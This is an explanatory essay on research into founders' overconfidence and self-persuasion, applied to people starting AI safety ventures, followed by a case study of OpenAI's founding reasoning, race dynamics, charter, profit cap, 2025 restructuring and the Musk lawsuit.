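Researchers know much more about ordinary entrepreneurs than about people who start AI safety ventures. They can also compare an ordinary entrepreneur's expectations with whether the business survived. Surveys and a market experiment show how people rate their own chances when they start something. Experiments on persuasion show how people's private beliefs change when they have to win over an audience, as founders regularly do.

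### What new owners expect

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Almost two thirds had started their business, and most of the others had bought one. Nearly half were in retail, and the typical owner had been running the business for a year. Owners answered the question "What are the odds of your business succeeding?" on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in ten, then used the same scale to give the odds for "any business like yours".

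| Chances of success out of ten | Own business (% of owners) | Any business like it (% of owners) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 8 | 19 | 12 |
| 9 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 33 | 11 |

On average, owners put their own business's chance of success at 8.1 in ten and that of similar businesses at 5.9. A third were certain they would succeed. Most owners (68%) rated their own chances higher than those of similar businesses, 27% rated the two the same, and 5% rated their own lower. Of the about 860 owners who gave businesses like theirs even odds, 183 were certain that their own would succeed.

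Earlier research had found that 50% to 71% of businesses close or change hands within five years. If success means lasting five years under the same owner, only 29% to 50% of these entrepreneurs could expect to succeed, so their average estimate of 81% was far too high.

But the survey didn't define success or specify a time frame. An owner who sells at a profit after three years counts as a discontinued business in the older figures, even if she considers the sale a success. An owner thinking only of the next year or two had reason to give a higher number. Most of the businesses had also already survived for some months, and the weakest businesses founded around the same time may have closed before the survey. The owners were probably too optimistic, but by less than the gap between 81% and 50% suggests.

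Cooper and colleagues expected well-prepared owners to be more confident than badly prepared ones. They looked at nine characteristics that earlier studies had linked to success, such as having partners, starting with more money, and having sold similar products for a previous employer. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. Owners who had been in business for 16 months or more were no more or less confident than those who had just begun. The weak relationship may partly be because the characteristics were poor predictors of success, since the earlier studies were few and didn't always agree. Even so, owners' confidence in this sample was almost no guide to how well prepared they were.

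The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. They advised owners to find board members and professional advisers who could judge the business more objectively. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test whether owners with such advisers judged their prospects any better. They also pointed out that optimism can be useful, because an owner who expects to succeed may work hard enough to do so. The typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more.

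### A market with too many entrants

Survey respondents lose no money by being too optimistic, so Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, ran an experiment in which people's earnings depended on their judgement. Each player decided whether to enter a market with a limited number of places. Entering paid more than staying out only for players who ranked high enough to get a place.

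Suppose there is room for four, so the four highest-ranked entrants share $50 and every other entrant loses $10. Each entrant beyond the fourth costs the group $10, so nine entrants break even as a group and ten lose money.

Chance decided the ranking in one version of the game, and a test of skill or trivia decided it in the other. Players saw sample questions, decided whether to enter, and then took the test. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Both versions had the same number of places, so about the same number of people should have entered each if they judged their own ability correctly.

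For some sessions, the researchers told recruits that skill would affect their earnings. The people who signed up presumably thought they were good at trivia, and many must have been right. They entered even more readily than players in the other sessions and lost money. Camerer and Lovallo called their mistake reference-group neglect. The volunteers seem to have compared themselves with people in general, forgetting that their competitors had also volunteered because they were good.

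The founder of the testing company could easily make the same mistake. She may be better at finding faults in AI models than 95% of software engineers. But if the people who start such companies all come from the best 10%, half of her competitors are better at it than she is. Reference-group neglect would make her overestimate both her chance of winning customers and her counterfactual impact. If she assumes an average engineer would do the work in her absence, she will think the world would lose a great deal without her. But the person who would do it instead is probably about as good as she is.

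Grieco and Hogarth explain the extra entrants differently. They argue that people like taking uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even when they don't overrate their chances. Their experiment supported this, but they also found reference-group neglect, so that part of the original result doesn't depend on which explanation of the extra entrants is right.

### When most people can reasonably think they are above average

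Many studies have found that most people rate themselves above average. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) showed that this kind of evidence, which researchers had long taken as proof of overconfidence, can't show that people misjudge themselves, though they may.

Their earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), explains why with an example. A population contains equal numbers of bad, middling and good drivers, who have an 80%, 40% and 0% chance of causing an accident in a given period. At first nobody knows which kind of driver they are. After one period, 60% have caused no accident. For each of them, the chance of being a good driver has risen from a third to five ninths, and the chance of being a bad one has fallen to one ninth. This 60% of the population should now rate themselves above average, without any error in reasoning.

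New founders are in a similar position if most of them get some early encouragement, such as a grant or a first customer. Each can reasonably take it as a good sign, so most will think they are better than the typical founder.

The market experiment has the same weakness. Benoît and Dubra analyse a simplified game with two players and room for one. An entrant who is alone or ranks higher earns 1, and the lower-ranked of two entrants loses 3. When chance decides the ranking, each player should enter half the time, which gives one entrant on average. Suppose instead that skill decides the ranking, and that the better player always knows the answer to the sample question while the worse player knows it half the time. A player who knows the answer then has a two in three chance of being the better one. By their formula, players who know the answer should enter three quarters of the time, and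 those who don't should stay out. The average number of entrants rises to 1.125, even though both players reason perfectly.

They suggest looking at profits instead. Players who reason correctly may enter more often, but they won't lose money on average. Players in Camerer and Lovallo's ordinary sessions didn't lose money on average either, so the best evidence of a real mistake comes from the sessions with volunteers, which Benoît and Dubra treat as a separate problem.

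Only so many people can reasonably rank themselves near the top. If people place themselves in a top group only when they more likely than not belong there, the number who can reasonably do so is at most twice the size of the group. Up to 40% of people can therefore reasonably think they are in the top 20%. In a well-known survey of drivers, 46% of the Americans put themselves in the top 20% for skill, which is 26 percentage points more than can actually be there but only 6 points above the 40% limit.

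Benoit, Dubra and Moore later ran two experiments designed to meet this objection (*Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*). People still overrated themselves relative to others, by more than the theory could explain if they cared only about money. However, both experiments used easy quizzes, which matters a great deal.

High stated probabilities are also harder to explain as rational than high self-rankings. If people start with accurate information and reason correctly, their average stated chance of success should match the share who succeed, because good and bad signals balance out. In the driving example, 60% of people put their chance of being a good driver at five ninths and the other 40% put it at zero, which averages to one third. So if far fewer than 81% of the surveyed owners succeeded, in whatever sense they had in mind, they were too optimistic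 as a group. Cooper and colleagues planned to follow the businesses for two more years, but their 1988 paper contains only the owners' expectations.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz answers right when you got three. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range contains it less than half the time.

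People usually overestimate their own performance on hard tasks, while overplacement, the mistaken belief that they did better than others, usually occurs on easy ones. Suppose a student expects everyone to get about five out of ten on a quiz, but it is very hard and everyone gets two. She can partly tell that it went badly, so she guesses that she got three. She knows less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, at four. She has overestimated her own score but wrongly believes she did worse than the others. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets eight, she might guess seven for herself and six for the others, and wrongly believe she did better than them.

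Reducing the risk from advanced AI is very hard, so on this theory a safety founder will tend to overestimate what her company achieves, but may also suspect that other organisations are achieving more. Findings that drivers think they are better than other drivers are therefore weak evidence about her. The surveyed business owners don't fit the theory well, since they rated themselves above similar businesses and were probably also too optimistic about themselves.

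Overprecision is probably the most dangerous of the three for someone judging net impact. In the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, the founder's corrected estimate was +0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.89, which left a 25% chance that her idea was harmful. If she is overconfident and halves the standard deviation but keeps the same estimate, the chance of harm seems to be only 9%, and she will worry much less about being wrong.

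An adviser may not be able to test a founder for overconfidence on one task and adjust all of her estimates accordingly. Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence when forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement on one task did not carry over reliably to the others. Overprecision might, but that depended on how Li measured it. The accuracy of a founder's sales forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to how realistic she is about her tests or about whether her company makes AI safer.

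### Optimists are the ones who start companies

Surveys of founders leave out everyone who considered starting a company and decided against it. That alone can make founders look overconfident.

Suppose 100 people are considering the same kind of business, and each has a 50% chance of success. Their estimates of that chance are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each person starts the business only if her estimate is at least 65%. About 16 of them will start, and their average estimate will be 73%. A researcher who surveyed these 16 would find them much too optimistic, even though the original 100 had no bias and none of the founders changed her estimate after starting. Real chances differ between people, and some founders would be right to expect better odds, so the average overestimate would be smaller.

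The same thing happens with estimates of net impact. Suppose 100 people consider starting a testing company whose true net impact would be −0.5, and their estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2. Each has an ordinary job with an impact of +1 and will start the company if they estimate that its impact would be higher. About 23 of them will want to go ahead, and on average they will estimate the company's impact at +2.2. The other 77 stay in their jobs, and nobody asks for their reasons. One founder is enough to start a company, so the majority's better judgement doesn't prevent the harm. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen without any self-deception.

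Every owner in Cooper's survey had already committed, so its data can't be used to separate selection from the researchers' own explanation, that owners talked themselves into optimism after committing. Separating the two would require asking the same people for their odds before and after they decide whether to start a business, including those who decide against it.

If selection caused the founder's high estimate, she can correct for it by finding out how many capable people considered a similar company and turned it down. This may not help if she talked herself into the estimate, because she is likely to find reasons why those people were wrong.

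### Becoming confident in order to convince others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar may give herself away by hesitating or fidgeting, while someone who believes what she is saying has nothing to hide. If Trivers was right, people should become more confident when they expect to have to persuade somebody.

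Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this in Munich with 288 people. Participants spent ten minutes on an intelligence test, and the researchers compared their scores within groups of four. The researchers then told only half the participants that they could earn €15 later by convincing other people, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well.

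Next, each participant privately stated the chance that she was among the best two in her group of four. She could win a prize either by being in the top two or through a lottery with known odds, and she had to say how high the lottery's odds had to be before she would prefer it. This rewarded honest answers, because a participant who exaggerated her confidence might end up betting on herself when the lottery gave her a better chance. Nobody she was going to meet would see her answer.

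People who expected to persuade others put their chance at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when one very pessimistic person was excluded from the comparison group. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 400 new participants, whose averages were 60.8% and 54.4%, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

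Half of the participants could be in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. In the second experiment, people with nobody to persuade overestimated their chances by an average of 4.4 points, and the prospect of persuading somebody raised this to 10.8. The 4.4 points might be partly due to the test feeling easier than people expected. That can't explain the increase, because everyone took the same test before half of them learned about the €15.

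The researchers also tested whether confidence helps persuade listeners. Before the meetings, they gave each contestant a hint about her result that was right three times out of four, so some contestants received good or bad news they hadn't earned. In the meetings, each contestant could say only one sentence, giving her chance of being in the top two. For every percentage point that the hint added to a contestant's private confidence, the listeners' estimate of her chance rose by about a third of a point. Roughly half of this increase came from the number she stated and the rest from how she came across.

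In a separate experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people who expect to persuade others overestimate how well they did, and that the extra confidence makes them more persuasive. One of the researchers, William von Hippel, had developed the theory with Trivers, so he had an interest in the result. The overconfidence may come from how people look for information. When participants could gather information about their own performance, those who expected to persuade others looked for it in ways more likely to bring good news.

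A founder has plenty of opportunities to gather evidence selectively. In the week before a big pitch, she might call the customer who loved her last report and put off calling the one who didn't renew. She would then go into the meeting with honest reasons for confidence, but with only half of the evidence.

### Debaters who didn't choose their side

An intelligence test is very different from a founder's claims about the world. Debating competitions are a closer comparison, because debaters argue about questions of fact and value rather than about themselves. Shortly before each debate, the organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against the motion.

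*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) used international debating competitions as an experiment. Debaters were asked about facts that bore on the motion and about their confidence in their side's position, and were paid for accurate answers. Both their factual beliefs and their confidence shifted towards the side they had been assigned. The first version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reported that debaters also became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side.

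The debaters were experienced and knew that their sides had been assigned at random. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side, and also when the researchers made accurate answers ten times as valuable.

Random assignment makes it possible to isolate the effect of arguing for a position, which a survey can't do. Suppose a survey finds that safety founders see an 80% chance that their ventures do good, while other AI researchers put the chance for the same ventures at 55%. That gap could arise because founders know more about their ventures than outsiders do, because people with high estimates are more likely to become founders, or because arguing for the venture every week raised the founders' estimates.

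Debaters are assigned their sides at random, which rules out the first two explanations. On average, the two sides are equally knowledgeable and held the same opinions before they learned their assignment. If they disagree about a fact afterwards, having to argue for different sides must have caused the disagreement.

The researchers can also detect this bias without knowing the right answers. If debaters for the motion put a probability at 60% and debaters against it put the same probability at 50%, at least one side has moved for reasons unrelated to evidence. This method is especially useful for questions about net impact, where nobody knows the right answer.

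### A founder who pitches every week

Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common where true ability is hard to measure, competition is fierce and success depends on persuasion. They mention self-employed people who have to convince investors and customers. They didn't study such people, so this is a prediction from their results, but it describes the founder of the testing company well.

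Investors mostly want to know whether a founder's company will grow, so pitching to them gives her a reason to believe her sales forecast. Donors and recruits want to know whether the company will make AI safer. A talented engineer may be giving up a much higher salary to join her, and he will want to see that she believes in the mission. Conversations with donors and recruits are the most likely to change what she thinks about net impact, and even a founder who raises money only from investors will have them every time she hires.

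Nobody in these experiments pitched every week for years, so we can't learn from them how far a founder's beliefs would shift if she did. The effect might grow with each pitch or stop after the first. Unlike a debater, a founder also chose her side. Her beliefs may shift less because she was already convinced, but she also has much more at stake than a debater who will argue the opposite side in the next round.

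Even a small shift in belief can change a founder's decision when the odds are close, as they were for the larger venture in the earlier table. At a 48% chance of doing good, its expected impact was −0.4, so a founder who believes this before her first pitch shouldn't go ahead. If preparing to persuade people raises her estimate by 5 percentage points, about the size of the effect in the Munich experiments, she sees a 53% chance and an expected impact of +0.6. A founder who started at 80% would make the same choice with or without the increase.

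The debating results cast doubt on two remedies. An hour of argument with skilled opponents did not return debaters to the beliefs they would otherwise have held, so tough questions from investors may do less to keep founders honest than founders often say. The bias also persisted despite a large increase in the reward for accuracy, so reminding founders how much depends on getting the answer right may not help much either.

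Keeping the estimate separate from the pitching may help more. The founder could write down her odds before she talks to her first donor, to see later whether they rose without any new evidence. She could also leave the estimate to a colleague who never has to raise money or hire. Both ideas are based on the finding that people's beliefs began to shift as soon as they knew they would have to persuade somebody, but none of these experiments tested either idea.

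### Success and whether success would be good

In these studies, the business owners judged whether they would succeed, the players in the market game judged their skill at quizzes, and the debaters judged the facts behind a motion. None of the studies measured beliefs about net impact. A safety founder has to judge both whether her company will succeed and whether the world will be better off if it does.

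A founder who misjudges her chance of success gets only the size of her expected impact wrong, unless she is also mistaken about whether success would be good. Suppose she thinks she has an 80% chance of doing 5 units of good, but the real chance is 40%. She expects an impact of +4, when the true figure is +2. Starting the company is still a good idea unless she gives up something worth more than 2 to do it. But if success would actually do 5 units of harm, the true figure is −2, and a more accurate estimate of her odds would not reveal the problem.

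Ordinary entrepreneurs probably overrate their chances of success, though by an uncertain amount. The evidence for this mistake is stronger than the evidence that founders misjudge whether their company does more good than harm, which is the more dangerous mistake. Overrated odds give some reason to discount a safety founder's forecast of her company's growth, but much less reason to think she is wrong about its net impact. The persuasion experiments are more relevant to net impact because they show that people's beliefs shift toward the case they have to make, even on factual questions unrelated to their own ability.

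An incubator for safety companies could test this directly. It could describe the same proposed company to all participants, then randomly assign each to pitch it to donors or to argue before a panel that it would do harm. Before speaking, everyone would privately answer questions whose answers will be known within a year or so, such as whether any AI developer will delay a release because of an outside firm's tests. The organisers could pay for correct answers, as the researchers did with the debaters. If the people preparing to pitch gave more hopeful answers than the people preparing to object, the difference would measure how much preparing the pitch had changed their minds.

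## OpenAI: building the technology first so that someone worse does not

The public record of how OpenAI's founders reasoned is much fuller than for most founders, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against his co-founders released years of emails between him, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as well as parts of Brockman's private journal. They wrote most of it before anyone knew OpenAI would become one of the most valuable companies in the world. The record is selective, because Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence of a broken promise and OpenAI published other documents to defend itself. Neither side was trying to find out how the founders had judged their net impact.

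### The founding argument

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Altman proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit and whose staff would receive "startup-like compensation" if it worked. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court exhibits and emails that OpenAI released.

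In its launch statement that December, OpenAI (2015) called itself a non-profit and said the world would need a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Its funders had committed $1 billion.

The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. It is better for a careful builder to get there first than a careless one.
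3. We are the careful builder.
4. Our joining will not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

Neither Altman's email nor the launch statement mentions how OpenAI would affect the race to build AGI, but the argument depends on this effect. Suppose that Google alone would build AGI with a 10% chance of catastrophe. OpenAI joins and has a 30% chance of getting there first, in which case the risk would be 6%. The overall risk falls to 8.8% (0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 10%). But if competition makes both of them hurry and adds two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is 10.8%, which is higher than it would have been without OpenAI.

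In general, joining lowers the risk only if

p × d > r

where p is the newcomer's chance of being first, d is how much safer it would be than its rival, and r is how much the extra competition adds to everyone's risk. In the example, p × d is 1.2 percentage points, so joining does harm if competition adds more than that. The formula leaves out other ways to help, such as safety research that Google could also use, which would lower r.

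### Whether somebody would have built it anyway

The founders were probably right that they couldn't prevent advanced AI by staying out of it. They could check this at the time, because several of the world's richest companies were competing for researchers. Brockman noted in early 2016 that Facebook was paying $800,000 a year to one of the people he wanted to hire.

But in his email, Altman considers only whether people could stop AI, not whether they could delay it. If AGI would have arrived three years later without OpenAI, the extra time might have been valuable for safety research.

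Some of today's AI developers exist partly because of OpenAI, so their number doesn't prove that somebody else would have built the technology if OpenAI hadn't. Seven of its former leaders founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI, and The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that he admitted in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models.

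The claim that someone else will build it anyway must apply to benefits as well as harms. If Google would have caused much the same harm without OpenAI, it would probably have given people many of the same useful products. A founder who discounts only the harms will overestimate her net impact.

### Whether OpenAI was the careful builder

A careful builder is better than a careless one if somebody knows how to make AGI safe. If nobody does, good intentions make little difference to the risk, and d is close to zero.

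The founders had little evidence that they would be more careful than DeepMind. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but the emails contain almost nothing to support this. DeepMind was also founded partly out of concern about AI safety, so the difference may have been small. Of the four steps, this one flattered the founders most. On launch day, before OpenAI had done anything, Musk told the new staff that they had "right on our side".

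In September 2017 Musk was negotiating to turn OpenAI into a company that he would control, at least at first. Two other founders, Sutskever and Brockman, wrote to him and Altman about their doubts. They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that Musk's proposed structure would let him create one too. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.

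Nobody has been able to measure whether OpenAI has been more careful than Google would have been in its place.

### Whether joining sped up the race

Signs of a race appeared immediately. On launch day, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. This shows that the two organisations saw each other as rivals, though paying researchers more doesn't necessarily make them work faster.

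A few weeks later, someone whose name the court redacted warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AGI, and that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. He considered the danger that an unscrupulous person might use the published work, but not the danger that it might help DeepMind move faster.

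In July 2017 Sutskever reported to Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms", and listed this as good news. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, saw this kind of help as a problem. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. In the formula, p would then be close to zero, leaving only r. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change. Karpathy and Musk both worked for Tesla and wanted it to fund OpenAI's work, so neither was a neutral judge.

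OpenAI's chance of getting to AGI first was much better than Musk thought. It went on to raise far more money, released ChatGPT in 2022 and overtook Google for a time. But ChatGPT also attracted huge investment to the industry and pushed rivals to release their own products sooner. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's success did more to improve its chance of being first or to speed up the race.

### Why OpenAI stopped relying on donations

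According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that OpenAI's next phase would need a for-profit structure. The talks collapsed because the others refused to give Musk full control. They then tried to raise donations, and Musk left in February 2018, convinced that they would never find the billions they needed.

OpenAI published this account three months before the trial and had good reason to present itself well, but documents from the time support much of it. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that competitive research now required computing clusters 10 to 100 times larger than before. Notes from a call that September show Musk himself discussing how to move from a non-profit to some kind of company. The promised $1 billion had not arrived either. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from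 others (Fortune, 2024). Altman said in 2019 that it would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (quoted in Vanian, 2019).

This explains why a non-profit couldn't keep up with Google, but not why OpenAI had to keep up. When donations fell short, the founders could have given up on building AGI first and done safety research instead, which needed much less computing power. But they had already rejected that option. OpenAI's 2018 charter says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough. Once they had accepted that, each increase in the cost of research became a reason to bring in more investors.

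OpenAI also has a case that it has done good. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a stake in the company, and OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion in January 2026. That is nearly a thousand times what the original non-profit raised in donations, and OpenAI says the Foundation is on track to become the best-resourced non-profit in history. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) adds that AI will give people far more capability and agency than the steam engine or electricity did.

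A foundation with a $130 billion stake in OpenAI could do an enormous amount of good. But the stake's value depends on the company's commercial success, so it would be just as large if OpenAI had made a catastrophe more likely.

### Pay and control

The founders saw early that money could distort their decisions. In June 2015 Altman suggested paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's startups, so that their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher who thought a project was too dangerous could then say so without losing money.

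OpenAI abandoned this separation in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm and gave employees shares in it. Brockman testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Instead of that separation, OpenAI relied on its non-profit board, which controlled the for-profit arm. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

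In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss explains why formal control of this kind can fail. A company depends on its investors' money, its partners' computers and its founders' knowledge, so even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise collapse. Weiss also doubts that outside directors always know enough to recognise dangers that insiders have missed. The events of 2023 fit his first point, although they don't show that the board was right to dismiss Altman.

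### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise addresses the weakest part of the founding argument. If OpenAI really wanted a careful builder to win, it shouldn't have minded which one did, and it could have ended a dangerous race by stepping aside.

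However, the charter lets OpenAI alone decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or close to success, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. Under the 2019 rules, directors with shares couldn't vote on a conflict like this. But the other directors would rely on information from managers and staff, many of whom owned shares that might lose much of their value if the rival qualified. A stronger pre-commitment would have named an outside judge and set a deadline for acting on the judge's decision.

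The promise also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. If three companies are about level and each considers itself the most careful, each can expect the other two to step aside. OpenAI can reasonably say that the charter doesn't cover that case.

The condition no longer seems remote. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written in 2025 by critics of OpenAI's restructuring plans, quotes Altman as saying that AGI would probably arrive during the current American president's term, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, a rival could also be within two years of it. But Altman's April 2026 statement of principles doesn't mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August 2026, so it has not formally withdrawn the promise.

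OpenAI has also removed mentions of safety from other statements. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version leaves safety out. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch statement the day it came out, and that copy says AI should be distributed as widely "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Nobody has explained the edit, and it may mean little.

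### The profit cap

OpenAI's 2019 for-profit arm limited how much investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. TechCrunch called this a "rather high" cap at the time. OpenAI justified it by saying that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

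A cap this high could still reward investors for aiming for very large returns. Suppose OpenAI can either sell modest products that are certain to return 8 times the investment, or race to build AGI, which has a 10% chance of returning 500 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The table shows the average return on each dollar invested.

| Plan | Investor, no cap | Investor, 100× cap | Investor, 10× cap | Non-profit, 100× cap |
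|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest products | $8 | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| Race to AGI | $50 | $10 | $1 | $40 |

The 100× cap greatly weakens the investor's reason to race, but racing still pays slightly better than selling modest products. A 10× cap would have made modest products pay better, but it might also have scared off the investors, who rely on a few huge successes to cover their losses.

The last column shows a less obvious problem, which is that the non-profit meant to restrain the company received nothing from the cap unless returns were enormous. Its directors wouldn't have kept the money themselves, but they could easily have thought of all the good it would do.

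Weiss argues instead that an investor close to the cap will avoid risks because she has little to gain from further growth. If her stake is already worth 90 times what she paid, she will refuse a plan with equal chances of raising that to 300 or lowering it to 40, because a cap of 100 reduces the plan's average value to her from 170 to 70. Her caution is useful if the plan is a reckless product launch, but she would also refuse if it were two years of expensive safety work that would make the company more valuable later. Weiss adds that profit caps hardly affect large technology companies that invest mainly to get early access to new technology.

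### The 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to replace this structure. The plans would have moved control from the non-profit to the for-profit business and reportedly removed the caps. The open letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop them.

Both attorneys general approved a different version in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps. The Foundation received 26% of it and Microsoft held 27%, The Next Web reports. The Foundation still appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so the non-profit kept formal control.

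The new structure is better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse in the extreme case that the founders designed the cap for. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take at most $500 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually produced $400 billion in returns, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old rules, while its 26% stake would give it $104 billion. The Foundation therefore no longer needs OpenAI to be an enormous success to make money. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9.5 trillion under the old rules, but would now receive $2.6 trillion.

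### What the court decided

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had helped fund with about $38 million. He asked for more than $100 billion in damages, payable to the non-profit, and for the removal of both men. OpenAI said he was trying to help his own company, xAI.

The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. In May a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal.

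The verdict is even weaker evidence about OpenAI's net impact. The judge made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

### What the journal and emails can show

Brockman's journal attracted the most attention. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the founders' only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes both lines from the judge's order sending the case to trial. OpenAI's published rebuttal doesn't discuss the question about $1 billion.

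How bad this looks depends on when Brockman wrote it. That September the founders were openly negotiating with Musk about a for-profit company, and most people in such a negotiation would think about their share. But Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, says Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, which would make it look much more like deception.

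Newspapers have often misquoted another entry, from November 2017. The Next Web reports that Brockman called his commitment to the non-profit "a lie". In the longer passage that OpenAI published, he wrote that he didn't want to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". ("B-corp" was the founders' name for a public benefit corporation.) He was worried about making a promise he might break, but in the same entry he wrote that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end", so the entry doesn't clear him. The judge thought the journal could suggest that he intended to deceive, which was a reason to hold a trial, but made no finding that he did. Brockman testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk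 lawsuit*).

Neither entry is good evidence of self-deception, because a man who writes down that he wants a billion dollars isn't hiding the wish from himself. The wish might still have influenced what he believed about OpenAI's impact on the world, but the entries are about money, Musk and control, and don't record those beliefs. Financial ambition was also there from the start, since Altman's first email promised startup-like pay.

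Brockman also wrote that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Sixteen months later OpenAI created its for-profit arm without Musk. He had left by then, and Altman later reminded him that OpenAI had offered him shares and he had declined them. These changed circumstances explain the decision at least as well as the possibility that Brockman lowered his standards when they became inconvenient.

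Sutskever and Brockman's September 2017 letter is better evidence of motivated reasoning, because in it they described their own. They admitted that the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions. They had thought their shares were good enough, so they hadn't pressed Musk about who would control AGI. They also hadn't thought seriously about what would happen if they succeeded, because expecting success had seemed arrogant. They noticed the mistake when they were about to make a final commitment, and told the people most likely to be angry about it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they made a firm commitment to stay.

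The clearest example of overconfidence about safety is an email that Brockman sent Musk in January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Researchers had not solved it by January 2021 and are still working on it. The belief served OpenAI's interests because it made the company look like the careful builder that its founding argument called for.

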